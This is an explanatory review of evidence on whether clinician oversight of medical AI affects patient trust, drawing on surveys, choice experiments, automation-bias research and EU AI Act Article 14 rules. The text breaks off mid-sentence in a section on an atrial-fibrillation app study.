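# Does a human in the loop make patients trust AI-driven medical decisions more? The evidence

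## What oversight, trust and automation bias mean in medicine

Medical AI systems analyse scans, warn that a patient may be developing sepsis, and suggest diagnoses. A clinician usually stands between the system and the patient. A clinician who can accept, change or reject the system's output before it affects the patient is a "human in the loop". Radiology has the most of these systems, accounting for 723 of the 950 AI-enabled devices on the list that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had published by August 2024, according to Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*.

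Hospitals and regulators often expect that having a clinician in the loop will make patients trust the care more and that the clinician will catch the AI's mistakes. Either could happen without the other.

In a scenario Madanay wrote for an experiment, a patient has a low-dose CT scan to screen for lung cancer. An AI tool marks a 7-millimetre nodule in the left lung, puts the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommends another scan in six months. A radiologist looks at the same images, agrees, and signs the report. The patient's willingness to depend on that report is *trust*. Acting on it, by waiting six months and coming back for the scan, is *reliance*. If the tool has underestimated the cancer risk, and the radiologist signs because its result looked certain, the radiologist has shown *automation bias*. The patient can't see this, because a radiologist who glanced at the AI's result and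 clicked "agree" can produce the same report as one who studied the scan for ten minutes before opening the result.

### Forms of oversight

"Oversight" covers several arrangements that give the clinician very different amounts of work and control. In the most demanding, a clinician must check every AI output before it takes effect. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this arrangement, in which a clinician evaluates an AI recommendation and then implements, modifies or rejects it.

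A power to override is a weaker form of oversight, because the AI's output takes effect unless the clinician steps in. For example, if software that sorts a radiologist's queue by urgency wrongly ranks a scan low, the scan stays there until somebody notices.

When the doctor makes the final decision, the AI's output is one input alongside the patient's history and the doctor's own reading, so there may be no AI "decision" to approve.

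Finally, a clinician may merely be present. Bracic and colleagues asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary visits about a rash. In every visit, a booth photographed the rash and an AI model gave an initial diagnosis. One line in the description stated whether a clinician was present. The researchers meant presence to stand in for oversight, but respondents had to guess what the clinician would do. Those who picked the visit with a clinician may have wanted someone to check the diagnosis, or only someone to talk to.

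A clinician who reviews every output or makes the final decision is a human in the loop. One who can override the system counts only if they act before the output reaches the patient, and being present is not enough. Some systems involve no clinician in the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial of an autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Among 900 people with diabetes, the system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, and no specialist re-read the images at the point of care.

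### Two comparisons

Researchers who study patients' trust ask one of two questions, and the answers are easy to confuse.

- *AI alone against AI with clinician review.* The AI produces the decision in both conditions, and the researchers add a clinician who checks it.
- *Doctor alone against doctor assisted by AI.* The doctor decides in both conditions, and the researchers add the AI as an input.

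Whether combining a doctor with AI raises or lowers trust depends on the baseline. Suppose patients rate their trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, at 2.5 for an AI alone, 3.5 for an AI and a doctor together, and 4 for a doctor alone. Adding the doctor to the AI raises trust by one point, but adding the AI to the doctor lowers it by half a point. So a human in the loop increases these patients' trust in AI-driven decisions, even though they trust their doctor less when the doctor uses AI.

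In the rash experiment, adding a clinician to an AI made a visit clearly more attractive to respondents. But in Madanay's lung-scan experiment, adding an AI to a clinician had no detectable effect. Average agreement with the recommendation was 4.57 out of 6 among participants who read about a radiologist working alone and 4.55 among those who read that an AI had reached the same conclusion, a difference well within chance. The two experiments used different people, scenarios and measures, so comparing them illustrates the distinction but doesn't measure its size.

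The invented ratings also group two different arrangements under "AI and doctor together". Either AI makes the decision and a clinician checks it, or a doctor makes the decision with advice from AI. Patients may well respond differently to the two, so a study of one is weak evidence about the other.

The relevant comparison depends on what care the patient would otherwise get. In a hospital where radiologists already read every scan, the alternative to the new system is a doctor alone, so a finding that patients prefer reviewed AI to unreviewed AI is little help in predicting whether they will welcome the system. The finding is much more relevant to a rural clinic that has no eye specialist nearby and is considering an AI camera to screen for retinopathy.

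### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a decision or its source. Trustworthiness is how far the source, whether the doctor, the AI or both together, deserves that trust. In diagnosis, trustworthiness depends largely on accuracy. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing decisions with a reference standard, as in the retinopathy trial, so the result doesn't depend on patients' opinions.

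Patients can rarely judge accuracy. Bracic and colleagues point out that patients' trust in clinicians reflects how empathetic and communicative the clinicians seem and how well they appear to know the patient, rather than competence directly. So if a study finds higher trust after adding a clinician, that doesn't show that care is safer.

Researchers measure trust in three main ways, most commonly with rating scales. Bracic and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust each diagnosis, from 1 ("would not trust at all") to 5 ("would trust a great deal"). Madanay asked participants how far they agreed with the radiologist's recommendation and how good a provider the radiologist seemed, but did not ask explicitly about trust. It matters whether a question is about the doctor or the diagnosis, because a patient can think well of a doctor and still doubt one diagnosis.

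Another measure is to have people choose between options, which forces them to trade one feature against another, as ratings do not. But respondents in the rash experiment had to pick one visit from each pair even if they were unsure, so their choices show which visit they preferred but not whether they would have accepted either.

Adherence is the measure closest to reliance. For patients, it means whether they return for the scan or take the drug, and for clinicians, how often they go along with the AI. Adherence can differ from ratings. In Madanay's radiologist-only group, average agreement with the advice to wait six months was fairly high, yet only 63% of participants chose to wait when asked which test they wanted next, while the other 37% wanted further imaging at once. The choice was also hypothetical, without the cost, radiation or worry of a real one.

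Trust should be *calibrated*, meaning high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong, so neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Suppose one radiologist accepts an AI's reading in 95% of the cases where it is right and 90% of the cases where it is wrong. A second accepts 90% of the right readings and 30% of the wrong ones. The first trusts the AI more, but the second is much better calibrated, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is 60 percentage points rather than 5. Researchers can compute that gap only if they know which outputs were wrong. Trust ratings from patients who never learn whether their diagnosis was correct don't measure it.

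Sánchez describes how calibrated and uncalibrated reliance, the two ends of a continuum, might look in practice. A clinician with calibrated reliance forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. A clinician with uncalibrated reliance anchors on the output and defers to it when the two disagree. No study in the review classified real clinicians this way.

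### Why patients might want a human

Researchers have proposed several reasons, and the reasons call for different kinds of oversight.

One worry about medical AI is *uniqueness neglect*, the belief that an algorithm will overlook what is particular to the patient's own case, which Chiara Longoni and colleagues tested in a series of experiments. Patients can have the same worry about doctors. Bracic and colleagues cite work by Frank and colleagues, who found that patients were more likely to prefer an AI's diagnosis when they believed that clinicians would not consider their unique characteristics. To relieve this worry, a clinician needs some knowledge of the patient and the authority to depart from the AI's output. A radiologist who signs a hundred reports a day without meeting the patients may not have much of either.

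Another is accountability. One source of resistance that Madanay lists is the belief that nobody can hold an AI accountable for its errors. Sánchez similarly writes that a patient can attribute a mistake to an identified, licensed clinician, whereas responsibility for an AI's mistake is spread across the developer, the hospital and the user. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's public health service, now has its first cases in which AI may have played a part. A clinician's signature gives the patient someone to hold responsible, even if the clinician barely looked at the scan.

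Patients may also want empathy and someone who can explain the decision. Madanay notes that people understand, or feel they understand, an AI's decision-making less well than a human's. A clinician who is present and takes the time to talk could meet much of this need without reviewing the decision.

Some patients also want a doctor involved because they believe that AI performs worse than doctors do, and they want its mistakes caught. Oversight meets this need only if the clinician actually finds the mistakes. So if patients say that they trust an AI more once a clinician is involved, their reason matters, because a review that catches no errors can still provide accountability and kindness.

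### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss what the system failed to flag. Sánchez recounts that human-factors researchers first described it in aviation and that others later documented it among clinicians using decision-support software.

Automation bias has two forms. An *error of commission* means acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, or a radiologist tells a patient with a suspicious nodule to wait six months because the AI rated it benign. An *error of omission* means failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a pilot misses a loss of altitude because no alarm sounds, or a radiologist overlooks a second nodule that the AI did not mark. In the mammography experiments from Sánchez's review, readers did worse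 both when the AI's suggestion was wrong and when the AI missed a cancer.

A clinician making the same mistake as the AI is not enough to establish automation bias. If the radiologist would have missed the second nodule anyway, the AI did not cause the error. Researchers therefore need to know how clinicians perform on the same kind of case without the AI, or with correct output from it.

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake for safety. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewing clinician corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. If each case has one right answer, the share of wrong decisions that reach patients is

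*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

With no review, the share is *e*. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician wrongly changes 1% of its correct outputs (again, invented figures). If the clinician corrects 40% of the AI's errors, the error rate falls from 5% to about 4%. If automation bias cuts that 40% to 10%, the error rate rises to about 5.5%, and patients would have done better without review. Review breaks even when the clinician corrects 19% of the AI's errors, regardless of how much patients trust it.

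### Where the rules call for oversight

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. The Article requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, where two people must do so, with some exceptions. The Act names no other cognitive bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming this one. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because device law already requires an outside body to assess them, according to the law firm Taylor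 Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The amending law of July 2026, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amending law also allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already protects people equally well, so the duty could narrow for medical devices before it applies. The US, Canadian and UK device regulators instead set out ten joint principles for developers, which the UK regulator published as MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). The seventh covers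 models that have a "human in the loop" and emphasises how the "Human-AI team" performs rather than the model in isolation. It does not require a human in the loop, although Madanay cites it as an example of policy that favours one.

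## What patients say in surveys and interviews

Most Americans who are open to AI in medical decisions want a person to check its work, so public opinion roughly matches rules that call for human oversight. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 about eight tasks. For each task, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it on its own, open to it if a human did a final review, or not open to it.

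| Task | AI with a final human review | AI on its own | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation for patients | 52% | 26% | 12% |
| Appointment scheduling | 44% | 29% | 18% |
| Prescription refills | 53% | 17% | 21% |
| Note-taking during visits | 56% | 13% | 23% |
| Analysis of medical scans | 60% | 6% | 26% |
| Explanation of lab results | 53% | 8% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 47% | 3% | 41% |
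| Decisions on insurance claims | 38% | 5% | 46% |

Each row adds up to roughly 90%, because some people gave none of the three answers.

Patients are more likely to want human review as the stakes rise. Among people open to AI in some form for a given task, about 60% wanted a final human review for scheduling an appointment, 67% for translation, 91% for scans and 94% for diagnosis. But 41% of all respondents turned down AI diagnosis even when they could have chosen it with a human review. Either human review is not enough for them, or their objection has little to do with whether someone checks the AI's work.

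CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* describes 41% of respondents as not wanting AI to make a diagnosis "on its own". That figure is easy to misread, because the 47% who insisted on a review didn't want this either, which brings the total to 88%.

In the same survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with their own provider using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable and 10% were not sure. Yet half were open to AI making a diagnosis, with or without review. If everyone answered both questions, at least one person in ten was open to AI diagnosis but uncomfortable with AI in their own care. People can be open to something without being comfortable with it, and they may tolerate AI in medicine generally while hoping that their own doctor doesn't use it.

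### When a doctor can override the AI

The West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America asked 5,330 US adults about a weaker form of oversight, in which a doctor can override the AI. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, describes the condition as a clinician who can "review and override" the decisions, which sounds more demanding because it suggests that the clinician looks at each one. Respondents may also have confused a doctor being able to override decisions with a doctor reviewing each one.

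When the pollsters asked about medical images such as X-rays, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing them if a doctor could override it, 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI, and 13% with AI reviewing them without a doctor. For medication decisions, the figures were 49%, 45% and 11%.

Comfort was about 40 percentage points higher when a doctor was involved than with AI alone, and it differed little between doctor-led and AI-led care. For medication, respondents were slightly more comfortable with the AI leading. The most likely explanation is that respondents noticed whether a doctor was involved and paid less attention to the doctor's role. All three arrangements include AI, so the answers can't show whether people would prefer a doctor working without it.

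### Who should make the decision

Hospital patients in many countries also want a doctor to make the final decision. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries and found that they preferred decisions led by physicians. According to *AI is everywhere in healthcare now*, New Atlas' account of the survey, 72.9% favored AI as an assistant, with clinicians deciding. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and 6.6% supported diagnosis by a physician alone.

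A US survey from November 2025 points the other way on doctors working alone. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 adults which of several scenarios they would trust most if they needed a complex diagnosis:

- The doctor uses only their own expertise (62.8%).
- The doctor makes a diagnosis first and then uses AI to confirm it (26.7%).
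- The AI makes a diagnosis first, and the doctor reviews and confirms it (7.8%).

The remaining 2.7% had no preference or didn't know.

AI with clinician review came well behind the other two arrangements. Kirchberger nevertheless concludes that the public clearly prefers AI as "a supportive, physician-led tool" to rejecting it entirely. That preference is hard to see in these answers, since only about a third of respondents chose either scenario that included AI. But the other two-thirds don't necessarily reject AI, because Kirchberger asked only for a first choice. Suppose every respondent's trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4.2 for the doctor alone, 4.1 for the doctor with AI as a second opinion, and 4.0 for the AI with a doctor as reviewer. Everyone would then choose the doctor alone, even though they trusted all three almost equally.

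This also helps explain why the order of doctor and AI mattered a lot to Kirchberger's respondents but little to Gallup's. Gallup reported how many people were comfortable with each arrangement, and a person could be comfortable with several, whereas a forced choice turns a small preference into a large gap.

The gap between 6.6% and 62.8% for a doctor working alone is harder to explain. The 6.6% more plausibly counts patients who preferred a diagnosis without AI than patients who were "okay" with one, as New Atlas describes them, because that would mean more than nine in ten objected to ordinary care from a doctor. Even on that reading, the figure is far below Kirchberger's 62.8%. The lower figure comes from patients in radiology departments, whereas Kirchberger asked an online panel to imagine a "complex" diagnosis. People may well want an experienced doctor for a complex case, while reading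 X-rays is a familiar use for software.

### What clinicians expect of patients

Clinicians appear to underestimate how willing patients are to accept AI. In a separate West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions that a doctor could overrule. Thompson compares this with the 56% of patients who were comfortable with such decisions and calls the difference a 20-point gap.

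Subtracting 36% from 56% is misleading, because 56% is the share of patients who were comfortable and 36% is the share of clinicians who agreed that *most* of their patients were. If 56% of the patients in every practice were comfortable, the statement would be true for every clinician, and close to two-thirds of them were wrong not to agree. But a clinician who guessed that 48% of patients were comfortable would also disagree, and would be off by only eight points. The survey therefore suggests that many clinicians are too pessimistic but doesn't show by how much.

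Clinicians' own patients are likely to be sicker than the average adult. In the 43-country survey, 55.8% of patients in very poor health had a negative view of medical AI, compared with 6.6% of those in very good health, according to New Atlas. Clinicians who mostly treat seriously ill people may therefore be right that most of their patients would be uncomfortable with it.

Patients want clinicians to tell them when AI is used, but clinicians who expect objections have a reason not to. In Pew's June survey, 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tells them about any use of AI in their care (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). For diagnosis, 81% said the provider should tell them. The survey also found that 63% would like more say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 21% are comfortable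 with the say they have.

Patients also expect doctors to have more AI training than most are likely to have. Kirchberger found that 93.9% of respondents rated a doctor's formal training in the limits and errors of the AI they use as "essential" or "very important" to their trust. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year, but only 20% had received any formal training on it.

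### Why the figures differ

Support for AI in diagnosis or treatment ranges from 3% to 73% across surveys. In another survey, *Your doctor may already be using AI*, Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that one in four Americans are comfortable with this use of AI. Wolters Kluwer's survey, *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, found that 48% of patients are comfortable with AI "making a diagnosis and recommending treatment", but this result deserves more caution because the company sells software to clinicians.

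| Source | What people judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | AI making a diagnosis on its own | 3% |
| 43-country survey, in New Atlas | A diagnosis by AI only | 4.4% |
| West Health-Gallup, in Thompson | AI making medical decisions without a doctor's review | 9% |
| Handler and colleagues | Their doctor using AI | about 25% |
| Pew Research Center | Their own provider using AI for diagnosis and treatment | 30% |
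| Wolters Kluwer | AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment | 48% |
| Pew Research Center | AI making a diagnosis, alone or with a final human review | 50% |
| West Health-Gallup, in Thompson | AI making decisions that a doctor can override | 56% |
| 43-country survey, in New Atlas | AI assisting, with clinicians making the final decision | 72.9% |

Much of the spread comes from how clearly the question describes the human's role. Support is below 10% when the wording rules out a doctor, and 50% or more when it guarantees a doctor with the power to decide. Wolters Kluwer's item mentions a task but no reviewer, so some respondents probably assumed that a doctor would be involved. That would explain why its 48% is so close to Pew's figure for AI with or without review.

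The 25% and 30% don't fit this pattern, since both questions put a doctor in charge. Their wording may suggest that the doctor leans on the AI. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, paraphrases Pew's comfort question as asking about a provider who "relied on AI". That sounds less careful than a provider who reviews the AI's work. The question is also about a doctor starting to use AI, and people could easily dislike that change but like having a doctor added to an AI system.

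Offering a "not sure" answer changes the figures too. IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023) covers an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI and 39% were comfortable, leaving about 1% for any other response. In 2026, 60% were still uncomfortable, but 30% were comfortable and 10% were not sure. The nine-point difference over about four years may not reflect any decline in comfort, if people who would previously have chosen "comfortable" chose "not sure" instead.

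Preferences also depend on what people would get instead of the AI. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) reports an Australian survey of 275 adults. Only 16.4% had high or very high trust in healthcare AI, but 68.4% preferred an AI-generated summary of a medical consultation to no summary. Kirchberger's respondents could choose an experienced doctor instead of the AI, and most did.

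People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI", so their answers to the same survey question can be about different technologies. In a qualitative study by the California Health Care Foundation (CHCF, 2025), respondents' examples of AI in healthcare included early cancer detection, robotic surgery, automated phone lines and virtual try-ons for prescription glasses.

Attitudes toward medical AI vary with knowledge of AI, gender, income and age. Among the hospital patients in the 43-country survey, 83.3% of self-described AI experts viewed medical AI positively, compared with 38.0% of those with little knowledge of it. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 61% of men and 36% of women were comfortable with AI making a diagnosis and recommending treatment. Pew found that 55% of upper-income adults expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Age differences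 have reversed. In 2022, 44% of adults under 30 expected better health outcomes and 29% expected worse ones, but by 2026, 31% expected better outcomes and 45% expected worse. Adults over 65 became more optimistic over the same period.

Pew drew its respondents from a panel designed to represent all US adults. Busch and colleagues used a convenience sample of patients whom hospital staff could easily reach, so their percentages describe those patients and not the populations of 43 countries. Kirchberger also used a convenience sample, in which 65% were male and about 60% had a household income of at least $100,000. Men and richer people are usually more favourable to medical AI, yet this group gave some of the most sceptical answers of any survey. The forced choice is therefore a better explanation for the 62.8% than the makeup of the sample.

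### The reasons patients give

People who want a human involved often mention errors. One Australian respondent told Zhou and colleagues that "AI could make mistakes, which makes it unreliable for health care", and 62.9% of the sample worried that errors by AI tools could put their health at risk. When asked what would make AI acceptable, several respondents described a check, such as "having the information validated by a human". Another had little trust in the technology but trusted healthcare providers to choose an ethical system, which does not require anyone to review individual outputs.

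Worries about the relationship with the doctor are at least as common. In the 43-country survey, 61.8% feared that AI could reduce contact between doctors and patients. Pew's respondents were much more pessimistic about the relationship than about accuracy. 47% expected AI to make the relationship worse and 10% better, whereas 24% expected less accurate diagnoses and 29% more accurate ones. In Pew's earlier survey, 40% thought that AI would reduce providers' mistakes and 27% that it would increase them, yet 60% were uncomfortable with it in their own care. Fear of errors therefore can't fully explain their discomfort.

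Duong and colleagues held workshops with 34 adults in Queensland, Australia, to discuss four imaginary cases, according to a summary by epocrates, *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026). Participants' trust depended on their relationship with the clinician, support from the health system and how well the tool performed. They generally saw AI as one more input to a clinician's judgement. In a case about long-term care, their average trust rating fell from 5.1 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 7 when the researchers made it less clear how the AI would use health data and which organisations were involved. In cases of acute illness, participants cared more about fast and possibly lifesaving treatment than about data or their relationship with the clinician.

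A patient who wants a clinician in charge may therefore want different things in different situations. In a long illness, they may want someone who knows them and stays responsible for their care. In an emergency, waiting for a clinician to approve the AI's output could mean losing the speed these participants valued most.

People with a serious illness raised the need for human review themselves. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports on online workshops that included 11 people with Parkinson disease and six health professionals. Human oversight was one of five themes in the discussions, alongside trust and security, transparency and education, bias, and AI's psychological impact. This study and the Queensland one are small, and neither used a random sample. Alves and colleagues required participants to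 have a basic understanding of AI, and Duong and colleagues recruited partly through advocacy networks. Such studies can reveal reasons that a multiple-choice survey would miss, but not how common each reason is.

### Stated conditions and measured trust

People who say they would accept AI only with a doctor's review are stating a condition, which doesn't show that review makes them trust a decision more. Pew's respondents saw "on its own" and "if a human does a final review" next to each other, with no mention of a longer wait or a higher bill, so review looked like an improvement with no drawbacks. To measure the effect of review, researchers would randomly assign some people to read about an AI working alone and others to read about the same AI with a reviewer, then compare the two groups' trust.

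In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 88.0% of respondents agreed that they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed AI-generated summaries before sharing them, and 3.3% disagreed. This is the highest support for review in any of these surveys, but it is hard to think of a reason to disagree, because an extra check would not burden the respondent. The question also doesn't distinguish people whose comfort would rise slightly from those whose comfort would rise a great deal.

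The same participants also compared an AI-generated summary with a clinician's. They strongly preferred the AI's for quality, empathy and overall usefulness, and their guesses about which one the AI wrote were close to chance. Their general wish for human involvement didn't predict which text they preferred, though a doctor's review may still reassure them about mistakes they can't detect.

Most respondents also have little experience with medical AI on which to base their answers. Yam and colleagues report that 46% of US adults don't know whether a provider has ever used AI in their care, and only 16% say that one has. People's behavior may also differ from their stated views. In a poll by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 62% reported using AI to understand their symptoms before deciding whether to seek medical care.

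Patients who ask for a doctor's review don't necessarily believe that it will work. In Kirchberger's survey, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without critically questioning its results. The question encouraged that answer, so the exact percentage means little. But a patient worried about this automation bias could insist on a human in the loop and still doubt the final decision.

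## Choice experiments that add a clinician to an AI visit

Researchers can use a *conjoint experiment* to find out how much a clinician matters to patients without asking them directly. People choose between options whose features vary at random, and the researchers infer from the choices how much each feature counted. Bracic and colleagues ran their rash experiment this way with an online panel from December 2024 to January 2025. Every visit involved AI, so the experiment measures what a clinician adds to an AI.

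### From choices to an effect

The experiment had four steps.

1. Respondents read that they had a worrying rash and that, after some searching online, they thought it was dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A "medical professional" then directed them to the photo booth for the AI's initial diagnosis.
2. They saw two versions of this visit, side by side, with six features set at random.
3. They picked the visit they would prefer, explained why in a sentence or less, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.
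4. They repeated this for six pairs. Each person therefore judged 12 visits, which gave the researchers 36,000 observations.

The visits varied in six features, which make 192 possible combinations. The first three were whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, and what respondents learned about its training data. The AI performed worse than a general practitioner, about as well as a general practitioner, about as well as a specialist, or better than a specialist. The other three features were whether the FDA had approved the AI, whether the Mayo Clinic (a prestigious US medical centre) had certified it, and whether the local hospital had certified it.

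In one example pair, the first visit had a clinician, an AI that outperformed specialists and a certificate from the local hospital, but the AI's training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people. The second visit had FDA approval and an AI that performed as well as a general practitioner, but no clinician. A respondent who wanted both a clinician and FDA approval had to choose between them.

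Because the features varied independently, visits with a clinician were no more likely than the rest to have an accurate AI or FDA approval. The researchers could therefore compare how often respondents chose visits with and without a clinician. The difference is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. For the clinician, this is

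AMCE = average over *a* of [*P*(chosen with a clinician, given *a*) − *P*(chosen without a clinician, given *a*)]

where *a* is one combination of the other five features. The probabilities are themselves averages over respondents and over the rival visits in the pair.

Including a clinician raised the probability that respondents chose a visit by an average of 18.4 percentage points (average marginal component effect, AMCE, 0.184). Respondents chose one visit from each pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. If half of the visits included a clinician, respondents chose about 59% of those and 41% of the others.

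Press reports often confuse percentage points with percentages. The University of Michigan press release *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* says a clinician increased the likelihood of choosing a visit "by 18.4%", and the paper uses similar wording. The likelihood rose by 18.4 percentage points, from 41% to 59%, which is an increase of about 45%. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* reports that adults are "32.5% more likely to trust AI" that performs as well as or better than a medical professional. That figure is also in percentage points. It measures choices between visits, not trust, and applies only to an AI that outperforms specialists.

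The AMCE also looks smaller than the preference people show when choosing directly between a visit with a clinician and one without. In about half of the pairs, either both visits had a clinician or neither did, so this feature couldn't affect the choice. To produce the overall figures of 59% and 41%, respondents must have chosen the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time when only one visit had one. In the other 32% of those choices, they preferred the visit without a clinician because of its other features. That is hard to reconcile with the press release's headline, which suggests that patients accept AI only if a doctor is nearby.

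### A clinician against accuracy and certification

The effects that Bracic and colleagues report on choice, in percentage points, are:

| Feature | Compared with | Effect on choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 | 31.0 to 33.9 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 | 23.4 to 26.2 |
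| AI about the same as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 | 17.7 to 20.5 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 | 17.3 to 19.5 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information on training data | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.1 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | 11.1 | 10.1 to 12.1 |
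| Local hospital certification | No local hospital certification | 7.8 | 6.8 to 8.8 |

Adding a clinician had a larger effect than any single certificate. Its effect was about the same as that of raising the AI from below a general practitioner's level to that level (difference 0.7 points, interval −1.1 to 2.5).

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on the range of performance they chose. The 32.5 points compare an AI that outperforms specialists with one that is worse than a general practitioner, and a hospital is unlikely to offer patients an AI that it openly describes as worse than a general practitioner. Improving an AI from matching a general practitioner to outperforming specialists adds 13.4 points (32.5 minus 19.1), less than the 18.4 points from adding a clinician. So for an AI that a hospital might realistically use, adding a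 clinician could attract more patients than improving the AI.

Participants in other choice experiments also tend to put performance first. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies with patients, clinicians or the public. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 uses of AI these studies covered. However, where a study hadn't reported each feature's relative importance, the reviewers calculated it from the gap between the feature's best and worst levels. This method makes performance look more important when a study includes a very poor AI among the options.

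Trust ratings followed a similar pattern to choices. Patients' trust in the diagnosis was 0.68 points higher on the 1-to-5 scale when the AI outperformed specialists than when it was worse than a general practitioner (Wighton 2026, *Medical AI*). A clinician's presence also raised trust, but by less.

The results for choice and trust in the diagnosis differed notably in only one way. Adding a clinician had almost the same effect on choice as having an AI that performed at a general practitioner's level, but the AI's performance increased trust more. One explanation is that some respondents wanted a clinician for reasons other than the accuracy of the diagnosis, such as having someone to ask about treatment. When respondents explained their first choice in writing, 25.7% mentioned the AI's performance and 22.7% mentioned the clinician.

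### A weak AI with a clinician, or a strong AI without one

Suppose a patient chooses between two otherwise identical visits. Visit A has a clinician and an AI that is worse than a general practitioner, while visit B has no clinician and an AI that is better than a specialist. Compared with a visit that has no clinician and the weaker AI, A gains 18.4 points and B gains 32.5, so B leads by 14.1. That lead would shrink to 6.4 points if B's AI only matched a specialist, and the two visits would be practically tied if it only matched a general practitioner.

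This calculation assumes that a clinician adds the same number of points however good the AI is. But people may care much more about having a clinician when the AI is weak, because there are more mistakes to catch. If a clinician added 35 points when the AI was worse than a general practitioner and about 13 at each of the three higher levels, the average would still be 18.4, but B's lead over A would shrink from 14 points to about 9. Bracic and colleagues note that their averages give no insight into any particular combination of features. The averages therefore can't show whether patients would still want a clinician if they knew the AI was excellent, which is the case that matters most as these systems improve.

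Patients would choose B 14.1 percentage points more often than A when each is compared with the mix of other visits in the experiment. The margin could be different if patients chose only between A and B.

An AMCE also averages over people. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that a feature with an average effect of zero can still affect some people. Likewise, an AMCE of 18.4 points could come from most people slightly preferring a clinician or from a minority who insist on one. A clinic that stopped offering clinicians would become slightly less appealing to most patients in the first case and lose some patients entirely in the second.

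### Presence and verification

Respondents had to guess what the clinician would do, so the 18.4 points may reflect the value of having someone there as much as the value of having someone check the AI. Even in the visits with "no clinician", a medical professional directed the patient to the booth.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested a form of oversight closer to review. They asked 340 US patients to imagine that their healthcare provider had recommended a smartwatch or phone app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Each patient compared 16 pairs of product labels and chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. Some labels included information about oversight, defined as whether the patient's own provider had verified the AI's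 results.

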